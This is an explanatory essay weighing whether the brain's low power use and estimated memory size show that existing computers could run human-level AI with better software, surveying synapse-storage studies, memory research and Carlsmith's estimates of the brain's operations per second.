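# Whether the brain's modest memory and power needs show that better software could give one machine human-level intelligence

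## The argument and the quantities behind it

People often compare brains with computers to judge how much hardware human-level artificial intelligence would need. Human-level here means able to match a skilled adult across the range of intellectual work, including learning unfamiliar tasks. The brain runs on less than 25 watts, roughly what a lightbulb draws (Riaz, *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, 2026). Some estimates put the memory needed to hold a human-level mind at about six terabytes (six trillion bytes), which a single large server can have. From figures like these, some people conclude that today's machines are already good enough and that only better software is missing.

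Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, credits the classic versions of this comparison to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who tried to forecast when available hardware would equal the brain. The basic objection was that hardware does nothing without a program. Both men accepted this and offered further arguments about software. People who reason from 25 watts and six terabytes use the same objection to conclude that, since the hardware already exists, the program must be the missing part.

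### The premises

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it has human-level ability.
2. It uses less than 25 watts.
3. What it stores and works on would fit in about six terabytes.
4. A computer with those resources can do whatever the brain does, given the right program.
5. Such computers exist.
6. So software is what is missing.

Few people in this debate dispute premise 1. Premise 5 is true if "such computers" means servers with six terabytes of RAM (the fast working memory a processor reads from while it computes), since manufacturers sell them. These servers draw far more than 25 watts, but a wall outlet can supply the power.

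Only the power figure is a measurement, which physiologists can work out from the oxygen and sugar that the brain consumes. Nobody has measured a human-level mind in bytes, and the brain has no RAM to inspect. Much of what a person learns seems to be stored in the strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which also do the brain's computing. Estimating the brain's memory in bytes therefore requires deciding what to count and how much each item holds. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* describes the usual method, which assigns every synapse the same small amount of storage. It calls the method's assumptions simplistic because some synapses may store nothing, some information may be stored outside synapses, and synapses do not seem to be independent of one another.

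Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), uses an analogy for computing speed that also applies to memory. Suppose you want to build a bridge over the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the existing bridge is brick, you can count its bricks. If it is steel, you have to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. Even if you get this right, you only know how many bricks are enough, and a cleverer design might take fewer. The six-terabyte figure is a similar conversion, from the brain's memory to a computer's. If the conversion is right, six terabytes is enough, and less might be. But the conversion could be wrong and the figure too low, in which case the existence of six-terabyte servers would not show that one machine has enough memory.

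It also matters whether the six terabytes are meant to cover only what a mind has learned or also the spare capacity it needs to learn. In a later correction to his essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that he had been sloppy about the difference between useful stored information and storage capacity. His example is an AI model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. If it is trained on a single fragment of text, it has enormous capacity but almost no knowledge. Byrnes came to think that spare capacity is important for learning, because a learner has to keep track of many weak hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. On that view, a finished mind might fit into much less memory than it needed while it was learning.

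### What a computer has to supply

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which mentions only memory and power. The premise is appealing partly because of a result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr relies on this result in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021). In a footnote, lsusr considers whether the algorithms behind intelligence might run badly on ordinary computers, but thinks this is unlikely to be the obstacle "because universal computers are universal". But universality doesn't guarantee speed, and a program that needs a year to answer a simple question does not match a skilled adult in any useful sense.

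A computer has to meet at least four requirements. Byrnes's running example, a high-end gaming PC from early 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor, illustrates them.

The first quantity is operations per second. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The gaming PC can do about 83 trillion FLOP/s. For the brain, Carlsmith asks how much arithmetic would be enough to do the same tasks, and he says explicitly that this comparison doesn't depend on neurons doing arithmetic.

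Byrnes assumes his PC has 16 gigabytes (0.016 terabytes) of RAM. Disks hold far more, but a processor that has to fetch its numbers from a disk spends most of its time waiting for data.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from its memory. For this PC it is about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so the processor could read through all 16 gigabytes about 60 times a second. In the time it takes to read one byte, the processor could do about 83 operations. A program therefore has to reuse each byte many times to keep the processor busy. If it does only one operation per byte, the processor is idle nearly 99 percent of the time, and a faster processor would not speed the program up.

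The last requirement is power, measured in watts. A watt is one joule of energy per second. The difference between power and total energy matters when two machines work at different speeds. A brain running at 25 watts uses 90,000 joules on a job that takes an hour. An imaginary computer that draws 500 watts but finishes the same job in two minutes uses 60,000 joules, so it needs twenty times the power but less energy. A real gaming PC draws several hundred watts under heavy load.

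Operations, memory and bandwidth are resources that a program uses, while power is what the machine consumes to supply them. A 25-watt bulb uses as much power as the brain but computes nothing. The brain's low power use can therefore suggest that intelligence need not take much power, but it cannot by itself show that a particular computer is capable of it.

The requirements also trade off against each other. Carlsmith recounts that Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without enough memory to store the strengths of all its synapses. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required a lot of extra computing. Conversely, a giant look-up table with a stored answer for every possible situation would need hardly any arithmetic but an impractical amount of memory. Claims that rest on one quantity alone therefore call for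 caution, and Carlsmith applies this caution to his own work. His estimates assume that memory, bandwidth and other resources are adequate, and he warns readers not to infer from them which actual computers could do what a person does.

### Running, training and copying

A computer trains an AI model by setting its parameters from data, and the finished model can then be run to do work. Training usually takes far more computation than any single use of the model. One of Carlsmith's examples is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which takes about ten billion operations to classify a picture and took about a billion times as many to train. Another is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, which played nearly five million games against itself during training.

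Six terabytes and 25 watts are estimates of what it takes to run a mind that already exists. An adult brain has been learning for decades, which also took energy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this point to defend his industry's energy use, saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). He was comparing training with training, whereas people who compare a brain's 25 watts with the electricity used to train an AI model are comparing running with training. A server able to run a human-level program might be far too weak to produce one. That would not affect premise 4, which assumes the right program is already available.

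Training and running are less separate in a brain, which keeps learning while it works. Human-level ability, as defined above, includes picking up unfamiliar tasks, so a machine with that ability must also do some learning while it runs, by whatever method. An estimate of the resources needed to run such a machine should include that learning.

A second distinction is between copying the brain and matching it. A brain emulation is a program that copies the brain's parts and their interactions. A program can also aim only to do what the brain can do, by any means that work. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a laptop multiplying numbers. It can multiply them directly, which takes a few ticks of its clock, or it can simulate a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, transistor by transistor, which is slower by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He also gives a real example, the Super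 Nintendo games console of 1990, which generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to get it to full speed on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster. Rougher copies had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, usually with some patches for particular games.

These examples are good evidence that a faithful copy can need far more hardware than the job requires. They are weaker evidence that we can find the more efficient program. Everybody knows what a calculator is meant to compute, and the people who wrote the rougher console programs could see on the screen whether a game played properly. Nobody has a comparable description of what a brain computes when it learns a trade. Emulation therefore requires a big machine and an extremely detailed map of a brain, but less understanding of why the brain works. Matching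 may require only a small machine, but most of the difficulty is then in writing the program.

### Four conclusions that people draw

The most modest conclusion is that a machine with human-level ability is possible. It depends on premise 1 and a weak form of premise 4, that some computer, however large and slow to build, could do what the brain does. It does not depend on how much power or memory the brain uses, and Carlsmith grants it in his opening line. The main way to deny it is to hold that brains do something no computer can, a view associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. Such doubts are often about consciousness, but the argument here is about ability. A machine that did a skilled adult's intellectual work would count as human-level here whether or not it felt anything. One reader who took Penrose's side in the comments under lsusr's post thought that computation cannot explain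 conscious experience, yet still expected ordinary computers to produce useful AI that has no experience.

A much stronger conclusion is that existing hardware is enough. It depends on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 but not 2, and premise 4 must now cover operations per second and bandwidth as well as memory. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the limits of computing hardware, says in the discussion of *Brain efficiency: much more than you wanted to know* that "we are limited by algorithmic knowledge" and that existing hardware is sufficient, though he accepts that the machines would use far more power than brains. Byrnes also thinks existing hardware is probably enough, even a single gaming PC, and he sets a higher bar than a skilled adult, namely the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. But he assumes that somebody already knows how to build and train the machine and has spent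 a few years making it efficient, so his claim could be true today even if nobody can use it for a century.

The next claim is that people, or AI systems, can find the software. If the program has to run on today's machines, this claim depends on everything in the previous paragraph and on a premise missing from the list, that some feasible search leads to the program. Premise 1 supports that premise a little, since evolution produced the brain without understanding anything, though it had an immense amount of time and trial and error. The two figures don't support it, because a program that needs little memory and power can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

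What is missing is also open to dispute. lsusr lists four things that might be holding AI back (data, hardware, the difficulty of writing very complicated code, and a missing theoretical insight) and settles on theory, arguing that nobody knows how mammalian brains work. The inference from "the hardware is sufficient" to "software is missing" lumps all the other possibilities together. But a missing insight, a lack of training data and a billion-fold shortfall in training computation are very different obstacles, and the shortfall in computation is itself a hardware problem.

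The strongest conclusion, that the software will be found soon, requires all of the above and some evidence about the rate of progress. Carlsmith says that even if his best guesses about hardware are right, they do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will arrive any time soon. Within two sentences, lsusr goes from calling superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the human level) possible to calling it inevitable. But in the same post, lsusr suspects that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers, admits that this is gut instinct, and adds that if it is wrong, superintelligence will not be built by 2121. The forecast therefore shifts by generations depending on how complicated the program is, even though the hardware is the same.

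## How much memory a human mind needs

Premise 3 is that what the brain stores and works on would fit in about six terabytes. Estimates of the brain's memory range from roughly a hundred megabytes to 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes), more than seven orders of magnitude, so it is easy to find one above or below six terabytes. Part of the spread comes from ignorance about the brain, and much of the rest comes from people measuring different things under the name "memory".

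Storage capacity is the most information a medium could hold. Stored content is the information actually in it, not counting repetition. A program's working memory is everything it must keep in RAM while it runs, including temporary results. A one-terabyte disk that holds only a novel has a terabyte of capacity and, after compression, a few hundred kilobytes of content. The word processor that opens the novel may use several hundred megabytes of RAM. Premise 3 depends on the working memory figure. Neuroscientists mostly estimate capacity, and psychologists mostly estimate content. Nobody can yet measure the working memory of a human-level program, because no such program exists.

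The six terabytes are best treated as a round estimate, since none of the calculations below gives that number. A similar figure appears in qntm's short story *Lena* (2021), written as an encyclopedia entry about the earliest scan of a human brain good enough to run as a simulation. In the story, engineers compress the scan without loss to 6.75 tebibytes, about 7.4 terabytes. The similarity may be a coincidence, and a story is not evidence about brains.

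### Counting synapses

The usual estimate of the brain's memory capacity multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and eight bits make a byte. With 100 trillion synapses, six terabytes (48 trillion bits) allows 0.48 bits per synapse. One byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes.

The number of synapses is uncertain. Carlsmith allowed for up to 1,000 trillion, which would leave a twentieth of a bit for each synapse. Byrnes thinks 100 trillion is a much better guess. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to a calculation that assumes all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex.

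How many bits a synapse can hold depends on how finely the brain can set its strength. Two possible strengths make one bit and 26 make 4.7 bits, because 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron-microscope images to study this precision. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the branches (dendrites) with which a nerve cell receives signals. Stronger synapses have bigger spine heads, so the volume of a spine head can stand in for strength. Occasionally the same incoming fibre touches the same dendrite twice. The two synapses have had nearly the same history of signals, so learning should have pushed them to the same strength, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

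The team reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 287 complete spines. It yielded ten usable pairs, and two other rats yielded seven more. The spine heads within a pair were almost the same size. Their typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083. When one fibre touched two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39, and the two spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

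The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team calculated how many size classes fit into that range if an ideal observer, shown a spine from one of two neighbouring classes, must assign it correctly 69 percent of the time. At the measured precision, each class has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below. Since 1.17 multiplied by itself 26 times is roughly 60, the range holds 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little.

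At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold 59 terabytes, about ten times the six-terabyte figure. But the 4.7-bit estimate comes from 17 pairs of synapses in one layer of one region of the rat brain, so applying it to the whole human brain is a big extrapolation.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue with a method that counts a size class only if some spine falls into it. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If the spines were spread evenly over all 24, each would hold 4.59 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The agreement with the earlier result is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both results come from the same tissue.

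A neighbouring part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, produced a much lower number. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the 2015 method there in two rats and found 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. On the other side of the same brains, half an hour after bursts of electrical stimulation that strengthen synapses, they found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. Both numbers are questionable, because the method relies on synapses with a shared history ending up alike. On the unstimulated side, pairs with a shared history were no more alike than spines paired at random (the coefficient of variation was 0.46 either way). With only ten pairs on one side and eight on the other, the two sides did not differ significantly in how well their pairs matched. The 2.7 bits may therefore reflect the range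 of spine sizes more than how precisely learning sets them.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, did not use pairs. They collected published spine measurements from eight mammals, including humans, and calculated how much information the spread of sizes could carry, given an assumed amount of random jitter in a spine's protein skeleton. For volume and surface area they got 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine. The result depends heavily on the assumed jitter, since changing it by half can move the result by as much as 40 percent. It is also only a measure of capacity, because a spread of sizes that came entirely from random growth would give the same figure as one that came from learning.

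In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 cells of one type in the visual cortex of a mouse. In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two synapses onto another. The sizes were best described by two states, small and large, with continuous variation within each. The two synapses of a pair were usually in the same state, but the continuous variation in their sizes showed little or no correlation. The team speculates that much of this variation is spontaneous fluctuation.

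If that is right, only the switch stores learned information. In the best fit, 77 percent of the synapses were small and 23 percent large, which gives about 0.8 bits per synapse, or just under ten terabytes for 100 trillion. On this reading, half a bit per synapse is somewhat low but not absurd. However, the two-way split disappeared when the team included synapses from fibres whose cell type they didn't know, and they call their argument for a switch tentative. The two synapses in each pair were also typically 46 micrometres apart, whereas those in Bartol and colleagues' pairs were within a few micrometres of each other. If learning depends partly on activity in one small stretch of dendrite, distant synapses in a pair could differ because learning had changed each one differently.

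### What a brain can read back

An anatomist can measure a synapse under a microscope, but a brain has to recover its memories through noisy signals, and synapses often fail to pass a signal on. Bartol and colleagues calculate that for a synapse that succeeds one time in ten, matching the precision they observed requires averaging over about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one signal per second. A single signal therefore carries little information about a synapse's exact strength, although a neuron that adds up signals from thousands of synapses averages out some of the noise.

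Memory capacity is easier to calculate for model networks. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) studies networks that store pairs of activity patterns by strengthening the synapses between cells that are active together. When given the first pattern of a pair, which may contain errors, the network has to reproduce the second. If it stores too many pairs, so many synapses become strong that the wrong cells fire. In the simplest version, the Willshaw model, each synapse is either on or off, and the network can return at most 0.69 bits per synapse (the natural logarithm of 2), however large it is. Under biologically plausible learning rules, even infinitely fine gradations of strength hardly raise that limit. At 0.69 bits per synapse, 100 trillion synapses could hold 8.6 terabytes.

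But the same paper also gives a reason for a much higher estimate. Brains grow new synapses and remove old ones, and the choice of where to put a synapse stores information even if all synapses are equally strong. If a synapse could have gone to any of 1,000 places, the choice stores up to 10 bits, and 10 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses is 125 terabytes. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that the information in the strengths might be negligible compared with the information in the wiring. They support this with mathematics and simulation, and it holds only if the brain replays memories often enough for synapses to migrate to useful places. Still, studies of synapse size could miss most of the brain's capacity.

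The theory needed to calculate properly how much information the brain's connections store is still new. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) argues that researchers have a well-established way to measure the information in a network's firing, but no well-established way to measure the information in its connections. It develops a method for densely connected model networks, which are very different from a cortex.

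A brain emulation would have to record the wiring explicitly, which takes a lot of memory, but a program that only has to match what a brain can do doesn't need a map of the wiring. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so recording the sender and receiver of 100 trillion synapses takes about 925 terabytes, not counting the synapses' strengths. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail for such a map: which parts of which neurons connect, where the connections are, and how large they are. Each level needs more storage than the one before.

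The best-known petabyte figure comes from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, a 2010 *Scientific American* column by the psychologist Paul Reber. He starts from about a billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or a trillion connections. He then says that neurons combine, so that each one helps with many memories at a time, and that this raises the brain's capacity to around 2.5 petabytes. He doesn't show how he gets from one number to the other. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, 2.5 petabytes would be 25 bytes (200 bits) each, more than 40 times the 4.7 bits of the hippocampus study. Combining neurons can't make up the difference. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, but bits already count the logarithm of that number, so a trillion connections with 4.7 bits each hold 4.7 trillion bits (about 0.6 terabytes) however they combine.

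### What people demonstrably remember

Psychologists have also estimated human memory by testing what people retain. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer used experiments on reading and on memory for pictures to calculate how much the participants must have stored to do as well as they did on later tests. He found a rate of around two bits per second for quite different kinds of material. Over a lifetime, this comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

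Recognizing thousands of pictures takes little memory. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each over several days. When they later saw an old picture next to a new one, they picked the old one 83 percent of the time. A program could do slightly better by storing only a random-looking 15-bit code for each picture and calling a picture familiar if its code is on the list. With 32,768 possible codes, a new picture would match one on the list about a quarter of the time. The program would then have to guess between the two pictures, so it would be right about 87 percent of the time overall. Its list would take up less than 19 kilobytes. People do remember more detail than this program stores. In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (2008), Timothy Brady and colleagues showed participants 2,500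 objects. About 87 percent of the time, participants could tell an object they had seen from the same object in a different state or pose. Storing such details takes more memory, but far less than the terabytes that synapse counts suggest.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. A person who stored 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping or forgetting, would accumulate about four gigabytes. To fill six terabytes in 25 years, a person would have to store about 61,000 bits every second.

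A human mind may need more than four gigabytes, because the 10 bits per second describe what people do and decide, and a brain may learn from much more than that. A child who is learning to see, or to catch a ball, adjusts to a large amount of sensory detail that memory tests don't measure. If the brain kept even 10,000 bits per second of it, a 25-year-old would have stored about a terabyte. Nobody knows the real rate. Behavioural tests also leave out whatever people are born with, but this would add little, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte.

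In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses language models to estimate how much the whole cortex stores, including skills. He reckons that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and contain 100 times as much of this material as any person knows. That would put about one gigabyte in that tenth of the cortex and about ten in the whole. As a cross-check, storing 100 bits per second for 25 years would also add up to ten gigabytes, and he considers that rate too high if anything. He doubts that the rest of the cortex holds hundreds of gigabytes of non-verbal skill, because he believes that existing models for speech, image analysis and robot control would each compress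 to less than a gigabyte.

Ten gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes offers two explanations. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each have to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an image-recognition program can learn this once and apply it everywhere. More generally, synapses compute as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

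One reader fairly objected that the estimate nearly assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model already contained everything human-level language ability requires. The factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is also a guess not based on measurement, and the result changes in proportion to it.

Another reader persuaded Byrnes in June 2024 to raise his limit from ten gigabytes, which he called "pretty shaky", to 100. The reader cited people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that those books would take about three gigabytes if whole words were coded efficiently, but Peek also memorised phone books, which compress less well, and he may have stored more about each page than the words. The new limit is still only a sixtieth of six terabytes.

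### What a parameter stores

Since Byrnes wrote his essay, researchers have measured how much factual information language models store. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of factual information the training text contained. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. Quantising the models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce the amount stored.

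In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At two to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could have stored at most 44 to 79 gigabytes, so Byrnes's figure of 100 gigabytes was a little high but close. If each parameter stores two bits of knowledge, a model needs 400 billion parameters to store 100 gigabytes. If each parameter takes one byte of memory, the model takes up 400 gigabytes, or one-fifteenth of six terabytes.

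The microscope studies may overstate how much information a synapse stores. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, yet a model stores far less than 16 bits in it. Counting the distinguishable states of a synapse likewise gives an upper limit on what its strength can store, and learning may use only a fraction of that.

### What has to stay in RAM

A running program needs memory for its stored knowledge and for temporary data, such as its current thoughts and recent events it might still learn from. Byrnes argues in a footnote that the temporary data is comparatively small because the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron is already 20 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with six terabytes but twice his original estimate for everything a person knows and more than the RAM of his gaming PC. His conclusion holds only if the program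 doesn't track each neuron separately, and he expects that it won't.

Duplication could increase the memory needed. A computer engineer replied to Byrnes that a program processing many parts of an image at once needs a copy of the same routine for each processing unit, even though the copies add no information. He counted 68 trillion connections at one byte each, or 68 terabytes. That total is right for a program that imitates the brain connection by connection, but not for one that reuses a single set of parameters across the whole image, as image-recognition networks have done for decades.

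Byrnes thinks a learner needs spare capacity for weak hypotheses. This need is harder to dismiss, because a human-level machine has to keep learning. It would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. But Byrnes guesses that these hypotheses matter in less than one percent of the brain's synaptic activity, so a compact copy of the knowledge could handle the rest. The reader who accused him of assuming his conclusion considers capacity the more relevant number. Jacob Cannell accepts that the brain's information would compress well, but argues that compact storage requires extra computation. Byrnes says one of the likelier ways he could be wrong is that his memory argument is confused and a human-level machine will need 10 to 100 terabytes.

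Six terabytes is therefore more than enough to hold what a person knows, and probably enough for a program that stores knowledge about as compactly as a language model does. A program that has to preserve every distinguishable synapse strength would need about ten times as much. Measurements of brains can't show which kind of program human-level ability requires.

Six terabytes falls among the estimates in the table. The estimates given in bits per synapse assume 100 trillion synapses and extrapolate to a whole human brain from a simple model or small samples, mostly from rodents.

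| Estimate | What it measures | Size | Multiple of six terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Content retained over a lifetime | 125 megabytes | 1/48,000 |
| Zheng and Meister | Content, at 10 bits per second for 100 years | 4 gigabytes | 1/1,500 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Content, upper limit | 10 gigabytes | 1/600 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | Content, upper limit | 100 gigabytes | 1/60 |
| **Round estimate** | **Not specified** | **6 terabytes** | **1** |
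| Willshaw model | Retrievable content, 0.69 bits per synapse | 8.6 terabytes | 1.4 |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Capacity if only the small/large switch counts, 0.8 bits | 10 terabytes | 1.6 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Capacity, 1.9 to 3.4 bits | 24 to 43 terabytes | 4 to 7 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Capacity, 2.7 bits (unstimulated dentate gyrus) | 34 terabytes | 6 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Capacity, 4.1 bits | 51 terabytes | 9 |
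| Bartol and colleagues | Capacity, 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | 10 |
| One byte per synapse | Storage in a simple program | 100 terabytes | 17 |
| Choice among 1,000 sites | Capacity of the wiring, 10 bits | 125 terabytes | 21 |
| Sender and receiver of every synapse | Storage for a wiring map | 925 terabytes | 154 |
| Reber | Capacity, derivation not given | 2,500 terabytes | 417 |

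## How many operations per second the brain's work requires

A machine that can hold everything a mind knows also has to process it fast enough. Estimates of how much arithmetic this takes vary even more than estimates of memory, from about 1e12 to 1e43 FLOP/s, where 1e12 is a 1 followed by 12 zeros, or a trillion. Most of the spread comes from how closely each estimate follows the brain's biology. The highest figure is for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

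Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made the most thorough attempt to narrow this range. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The functional method takes a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain and scales up its computation to the whole brain. The communication method bases its estimate on how much information the brain moves around. The limit method uses the brain's energy use to calculate a ceiling of about 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that his experts were not a representative sample and that his way of finding them probably favoured people who expect low figures.

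### Adding up the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. It assumes that what happens inside a cell affects behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can then leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. It must do enough arithmetic to model the signals that cross synapses, work out when each neuron fires, and account for learning and any other signalling that matters.

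When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its fibre to its synapses. The number of signals per second is therefore the number of synapses times the average firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed rates of that order for the whole brain. But spikes cost energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and his own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, which biases recordings upwards. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

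- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1e13 signals per second
- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 1e15 signals per second

In the simplest model, each signal takes one operation. A spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, so the program only has to add a number. But real synapses sometimes fail at random, and their effect on the voltage builds up and fades over many milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for this rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure to allow for other complications, and estimates that signals at synapses require 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

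This budget includes no operations for synapses where no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand steps per second, that takes 1e17 to 1e18 operations per second, even with only one operation per update. Graphics chips are bad at skipping idle synapses, but Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem and weak evidence of how much work the brain does.

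The neurons themselves might seem cheap to model, since each has thousands of synapses. But a program may have to update a neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike in that time. The two effects roughly cancel. For 100 billion neurons, the cost depends on the model:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
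|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from AI networks, which passes on positive totals and blocks negative ones | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 millisecond | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1e17 |

Carlsmith suspects that doing the brain's work doesn't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, so he uses the computation for such a model as his high estimate. Izhikevich argues that his own model can do the same things with about a hundredth of the computation.

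Learning is one of the parts Carlsmith is least sure about, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A classic family of rules strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, which takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The standard way of training AI networks takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. A more elaborate proposal, by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't wipe out old. It might multiply the computation required by 2 to 30. But some of the changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines appear or disappear over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal for learning, which again keeps the total within 1e13 to 1e17.

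The matching ranges for synapses, neurons and learning are not independent. Carlsmith explains that he started from one operation per signal and saw that two extra orders of magnitude would cover most of the models he had come across. The older estimates he collected add little support, since most of them also multiply synapses by firing rates and would be wrong along with his if signals are the wrong thing to count.

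### Scaling up from the visual system

The functional method avoids having to decide which biological details matter. Its best-known version is Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec, who had programmed robots to see, estimated that reproducing each fibre's output would take about ten detections of an edge or a movement per second, at 100 calculations each, or a billion calculations per second for the whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses, so it would need 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second.

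But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, and some of its cells respond when an expected flash doesn't come. More recently, two teams trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells, one in salamanders and the other in primates. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s to cover a human retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed for a useful task, whereas the networks had to match the cells' output spike by spike. The researchers also chose the size of their networks, and nobody has shown that much smaller ones would fail.

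For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that needs about a billion operations per picture. Its five best guesses include the right label about 95 percent of the time, roughly as good as a person on the same test. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network uses 1e10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the network would have to be to handle unfamiliar pictures as well as people do. His guesses give a range of 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he admits that he chose one of the multipliers arbitrarily.

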